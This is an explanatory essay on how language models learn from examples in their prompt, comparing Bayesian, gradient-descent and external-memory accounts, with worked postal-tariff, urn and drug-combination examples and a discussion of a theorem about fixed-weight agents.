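### Choosing among tasks known from training

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, treat in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which the model uses the prompt to update the probabilities of the possible tasks. In their example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 continues with "Polish". On their account, the model was trained on many biographies that give a name and then a nationality, and the examples make that pattern more probable than alternatives such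 as a name followed by an occupation.

The probability of an output is then an average over all the tasks known from training, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each one. Xie and colleagues write it as an integral, which becomes a sum if the tasks are separate:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

Suppose a model knows two postal tariffs from training: the real one (3 per kilogram, plus 2 for a vowel) and "10 plus the weight". The second is far more common, so the model starts by giving the real one a probability of only 1%. Suppose an entry in a price list has a 90% chance of being correct and a 1% chance of showing any particular wrong fee. An entry that fits only the real tariff multiplies the odds of that tariff by 90. An entry that fits both leaves the odds unchanged.

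| Entry | Fits | Odds for the real tariff | Belief in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo, 4 kg, 14 | both | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| Riga, 5 kg, 15 | both | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| Turin, 2 kg, 6 | the real one | 90 : 99 | 48% |
| Ankara, 7 kg, 23 | the real one | 8,100 : 99 | 99% |

After all four entries, the model assigns a probability of about 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.89, to 29, the correct fee for a 9 kg parcel to Accra. That fee appears nowhere in the context, so this isn't verbatim recall. But the model hasn't learned a new tariff either, because this one was already stored in its weights and only had to be identified from the entries.

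If the starting belief had been zero, no number of examples could have raised it. Xie and colleagues' proof assumes that the task is one of those behind the training text. They trained small models on artificial text generated from five patterns, and accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt. When the prompts followed five other patterns, in-context learning failed. The 2023 survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* describes other work in which transformers did generalise to kinds of function that were not in their training data.

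Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, help to explain how both results are possible. They trained small transformers on mixtures of tasks and compared them with two ideal learners. A "memorising" predictor considers only the tasks it met in training, while a "generalising" one considers every task that the same source could have produced. (Here "memorising" refers to tasks stored during training, not to text in the context.)

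One of their tasks is to predict the colour of the next ball from an urn. Suppose training included only two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and the test urn has 60%. If 6 of the first 10 balls are red, the memorising predictor gives a 76% chance that the next is red. The generalising predictor, which starts with all proportions equally likely, gives (6 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 58%. After 60 red balls in 100, the generalising predictor gives 60%, but the memorising one gives 80% because it assigns almost all the probability to the 80% urn, which is the wrong one.

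The transformers behaved like the memorising predictor when training included few different tasks, and like the generalising one when it included many. With an intermediate number, models that had generalised began to memorise as training continued. In Wurgaft and colleagues' explanation, memorising fits the training data better but requires a more complex solution, which a model adopts only once it has seen enough data. So whether a transformer can learn a new rule from its context depends on the variety and length of its training. These were small models trained on artificial tasks, and the tasks in a language model's training text are hard to count.

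### Retrieving a task and learning one

In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024), one calculation covers both recognising a known task and learning a new one. Training tasks form groups, each with a centre. In postal terms, the model might have seen many tariffs of about 2 per kilogram and many of about 5, but few at 3. Examples have two effects on its beliefs. They make one group more probable than the others, which Lin and Lee call re-weighting, and they move each group's centre towards the rate in the examples, which they call shifting. For linear tasks, the prediction for an input x is

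prediction = x · Σ πₘ wₘ

where πₘ is the updated probability of group m and wₘ is its updated centre. If re-weighting alone picked out the cheaper group, the model would charge 18 for a 9 kg parcel with no surcharge. As the centre shifted from 2 to 3, the price would rise to the correct 27.

When the groups are tight, re-weighting dominates with few examples, and the model is in "task retrieval" mode. With many examples, shifting dominates, and the model is in "task learning" mode. The two modes produce different learning curves. A model that retrieves the right task improves quickly at first, while one that retrieves the wrong task gets worse before further examples make it better. For example, GPT-3.5 received a question about the colour of apples with its Korean translation, followed by a question about the colour of bananas. It answered in Korean that bananas are yellow instead of translating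 the question. When predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Xie and colleagues attribute such dips to the unfamiliar format of the prompt, so the dip alone doesn't prove that the model retrieved a wrong task.

Lin and Lee's experiment with GPT-4 shows both modes more clearly. Each example had two two-digit numbers with a question mark in place of the operator, and gave their sum plus one as the result.

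| Examples | Answers equal to the sum | Answers equal to the sum plus one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% |

With one or two examples, GPT-4 mostly did ordinary addition, even though the examples contradicted it. With 16, it usually followed the new rule on pairs of numbers that were almost certainly not in the prompt. This is good evidence that it abstracted the rule, though the rule is only one step away from addition. A tester who stopped at two examples would have concluded that the model could only retrieve, so it helps to plot how often the model gives the familiar answer and the correct one as examples accumulate.

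Another check is to give the examples random labels. In earlier experiments, this did little harm with up to 32 examples, as expected if the models were relying on retrieval. When Lin and Lee used longer prompts, errors eventually rose as the models began to fit the random labels.

### Are these models really Bayesian?

The Bayesian accounts predict that, whatever the task, a learner shouldn't expect its own forecast to drift in a particular direction. Statisticians call this the martingale property. For example, after 6 red balls in 10, the generalising predictor gives a 58.3% chance that the next ball is red. Its forecast will rise to 61.5% if that ball is red and fall to 53.8% if it isn't. Weighted by the chance of each colour, these two forecasts average 58.3%. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes evidence that language models violate the martingale property, from researchers who concluded that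 in-context learning is not Bayesian.

The order of independent examples shouldn't matter much to a Bayesian learner either. Yet in Xie and colleagues' own small models, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10% to 40%. The Bayesian account therefore describes which tasks a model can learn, and roughly how fast, better than it describes the model's exact calculations.

### The comparison with gradient descent

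Developers usually train models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Some theorists argue that a transformer does something equivalent when it reads examples, without changing its weights.

A parcel calculation shows why the idea is plausible. Suppose the examples are 2 kg for 6 and 4 kg for 12, with no surcharges, and the learner starts with a rate of zero. One step of gradient descent raises the rate by the step size times the average of weight × fee. With a step size of 0.1, the new rate is 0.1 × (12 + 48) ÷ 2 = 3, so a 9 kg parcel costs 27. The same sum can be written another way:

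27 = 0.9 × 6 + 1.8 × 12

Each stored fee now has a multiplier that grows with the product of the stored parcel's weight and the new parcel's weight. A simplified attention layer can compute exactly this. Unlike in ordinary attention, its multipliers don't have to add up to 1, so the answer can exceed every stored fee. In this case, combining stored cases and applying a rule are the same calculation, so even if we proved that models use gradient descent, we wouldn't know which description is right.

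*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points to evidence that transformers trained on random linear problems learn a form of gradient descent. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that this is weak evidence about models trained on ordinary text. One well-known theoretical construction needs some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, a far higher share than in the language model LLaMA-7B. It also builds the number of examples into the weights, but a real model has to handle prompts of any length.

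Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with gradient descent directly. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, but LLaMA-7B's predictions changed with the order of eight demonstrations. The model also generally did worse when the researchers fine-tuned it on the same few demonstrations than when they put them in its context, and it favoured different words. These results are strong evidence against an exact equivalence with ordinary fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against an equivalence with gradient descent on some smaller set of quantities inside the model, because the researchers couldn't test every candidate set. They call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

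### A theorem about unseen combinations

Xu and colleagues, who compared an agent's memory to a diary, accept that a model may do something like gradient descent in context. Their reply is that the effect disappears with the prompt. They also argue that agents with fixed weights may need far more experience than agents that learn by changing them. The argument has five premises:

1. Experience can change a model's weights or the text it receives, and an external memory changes only the text.
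2. The test of learning is how well an agent handles combinations of familiar concepts that it hasn't seen together.
3. If the agent has stored a combination, it answers correctly.
4. If it hasn't, its accuracy is at most a, even after it has retrieved related examples and reasoned about them.
5. A suitable learner that changes its weights can find the rule for combining concepts from a number of examples that depends on how complex the possible rules are, not on how many concepts there are.

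Suppose the concepts are drugs, and the agent must say what happens when a patient takes two of them. With k drugs there are N = k(k − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. If the agent has stored n of them, premises 3 and 4 limit its overall accuracy:

accuracy ≤ n/N + (1 − n/N)a

To reach an accuracy of 1 − d, it must therefore store at least

n ≥ N × (1 − d − a) ÷ (1 − a)

With 20 drugs there are 190 pairs. If a is 0.6 and the target is 90% (so d is 0.1), the fraction is 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75. The agent needs 142.5 pairs, rounded up to 143. Doubling the number of drugs to 40 raises the requirement to 585 of 780 pairs.

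For the learner that changes its weights, Xu and colleagues use a standard result from learning theory. The number of examples it needs is at most a constant times

[h log(1/d) + log(1/b)] ÷ d

where h measures the complexity of the set of possible rules and b is the accepted chance of failure. The number of drugs doesn't appear directly, so if h stays small, the gap between the two systems grows roughly with the square of k.

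### Testing the premises

The mathematics is simple and correct, so the argument depends on whether the premises hold. The value of a matters most. These are the requirements for 20 concepts and a target of 90%:

| Accuracy on unseen pairs (a) | Pairs the agent must store |
|---|---|
| 0 | 171 |
| 0.6 | 143 |
| 0.8 | 95 |
| 0.88 | 32 |
| 0.9 or more | no minimum |

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound vanishes if the model can infer the rule from its context well enough to reach the target on unseen pairs. The theorem therefore shows how many cases fixed-weight systems would have to store if they generalised badly, not that they do generalise badly. This reduces an old dispute about rules and stored cases to measuring a.

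A tester should give the model as many examples as its memory system could supply before treating its score as an upper limit, because the score can rise with more examples. In Lin and Lee's experiment, GPT-4 followed the new rule on 1.7% of problems after one example. If that were its limit, it would need to store about 80% of all possible pairs to reach 80% accuracy. After 16 examples it scored 83.2%, so it no longer needed to store those pairs to reach 80%.

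Xu and colleagues expect a to be low for one family of rules. The model must multiply two numbers, add a secret constant c and give the remainder after division by a prime p. With p = 11 and c = 4, the inputs 3 and 5 give 15 + 4 = 19, which leaves a remainder of 8. Anyone who knows the form of the rule can work out c from this one example. In their comparison, the learner that changes its weights considers only rules of this form, but the frozen model isn't given the form. A fair test would give it to both systems or to neither. Current reasoning models can do this arithmetic, so a could be close to 1 if the prompt stated the form.

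The value of a must be low when every pair has its own arbitrary outcome, because neither reasoning about stored pairs nor training on them helps with a new one. For rules with some structure, Xu and colleagues claimed a general proof that a stays below 1, but they have since corrected it. A learner may fail to identify the exact rule and still answer nearly every question correctly, because two rules can differ on very few pairs.

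Premise 5 also needs testing, because the theorem assumes a suitable learner and ordinary fine-tuning may not be one. In *Externalise the Memory*, Tu (2026) tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a cube. A teacher model looked up lessons and camera images from its earlier attempts, and Tu trained copies of the same base model on the teacher's successful and unsuccessful steps. Including the lessons and the teacher's reasoning in the training text raised success by only 1 percentage point over training on actions alone. Attaching the teacher's memory to a trained copy, without changing its weights, raised success by 34 points. The original model reached 48% with the memory and no extra training, about the same as the teacher's 49.3%.

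Tu fixed the hypotheses before training, but the comparison of training methods was too small to rule out a useful effect. On a harder task, the memory's advantage was only 6 points and could have been chance. Neither task involved new combinations of concepts, so the results don't contradict the theorem, but they show that training on experience may fail to put its lessons into the weights. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment with the opposite result, in which agents did better with their reflections stored in the weights, especially on new types of question. They acknowledge that nobody has compared the two approaches on a leading model with equal computing budgets.

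### The person with a notebook

Even a precise measurement of *a* wouldn't settle whether an external memory counts as learning. In *continual learning*, Letta, a company that develops agents with memory, calls updating an agent's stored text "learning in token space". It points out that two copies of a model with different contexts can behave like agents with different knowledge and abilities. *Learning on the Job* (2026) likewise treats an agent's memory as the part that learns while its weights stay fixed.

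People often judge competence in the same way. A surveyor who keeps formulas in a notebook is still competent, because clients care about the survey. If an agent can price any parcel with its notes, it seems odd to deny that it has learned the tariff. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes a related point with aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings. Large contexts and good retrieval might likewise make weight changes unnecessary, though the post also gives reasons for doubt.

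Xu and colleagues respond by asking what an agent can still do without its stored memory. They propose showing it concepts only in isolation over many sessions, then testing it on combinations. The test would compare stored cases, written rules, updated weights and a mixture of the three, with the same total resources. Each system would be scored with its memory available and again with the relevant record or rule withheld. Xu and colleagues would give up their claim about performance in any field where a fixed-weight system consistently did as well on new combinations as one with updated weights.

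Comparing the systems with memory available is a real test, because either could win. The test with memory withheld resembles the strictest grade of durability, so a frozen model's result is partly determined by definition. The result also depends on what counts as part of the agent. Tu's training changed only adapters, small sets of extra weights that a developer can detach. Detaching an adapter removes what the model learned through it, just as deleting a file removes a note. Xu and colleagues recommend keeping lasting updates in adapters that developers can switch off.

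There is still a practical difference, because a person with a notebook has to realise that it contains something relevant and then find the right page. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes how a growing store can crowd useful records out of the limited space in a prompt, so that an agent acts on outdated ones. Changing the weights avoids the search but can damage other abilities. Writing useful notes is also a skill. Letta's *towards agents that learn* concedes that models are good at using context but don't reliably write notes that help with future tasks. This fits the losses that Zhang and colleagues found when models kept rewriting their lessons.

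The three grades of durability separate where the knowledge is from what the agent has learned. The table shows whether each of four ideal agents, with no prior knowledge of the tariff, could give the fee for the listed Oslo parcel and the fee for the unlisted Accra parcel.

| Agent | Examples remain, with other text added | Only its own note remains | Everything supplied is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
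| Fixed weights, copies entries | Oslo | Oslo, if the note lists it | neither |
| Fixed weights, infers the tariff | both | both, if the note states the tariff | neither |
| Changed weights, memorised the entries | Oslo | Oslo | Oslo |
| Changed weights, learned the tariff | both | both | both |

The last column shows where each agent keeps what it learned, and the Accra question shows whether it has a rule. For a model with fixed weights, the middle column is the most informative. If the model's note states only "3 per kilogram, plus 2 for a vowel", it has no stored parcels left, yet the value of *a* could be close to 1. The theorem then sets no minimum number of examples to store, because the agent has already written down the rule it needs.
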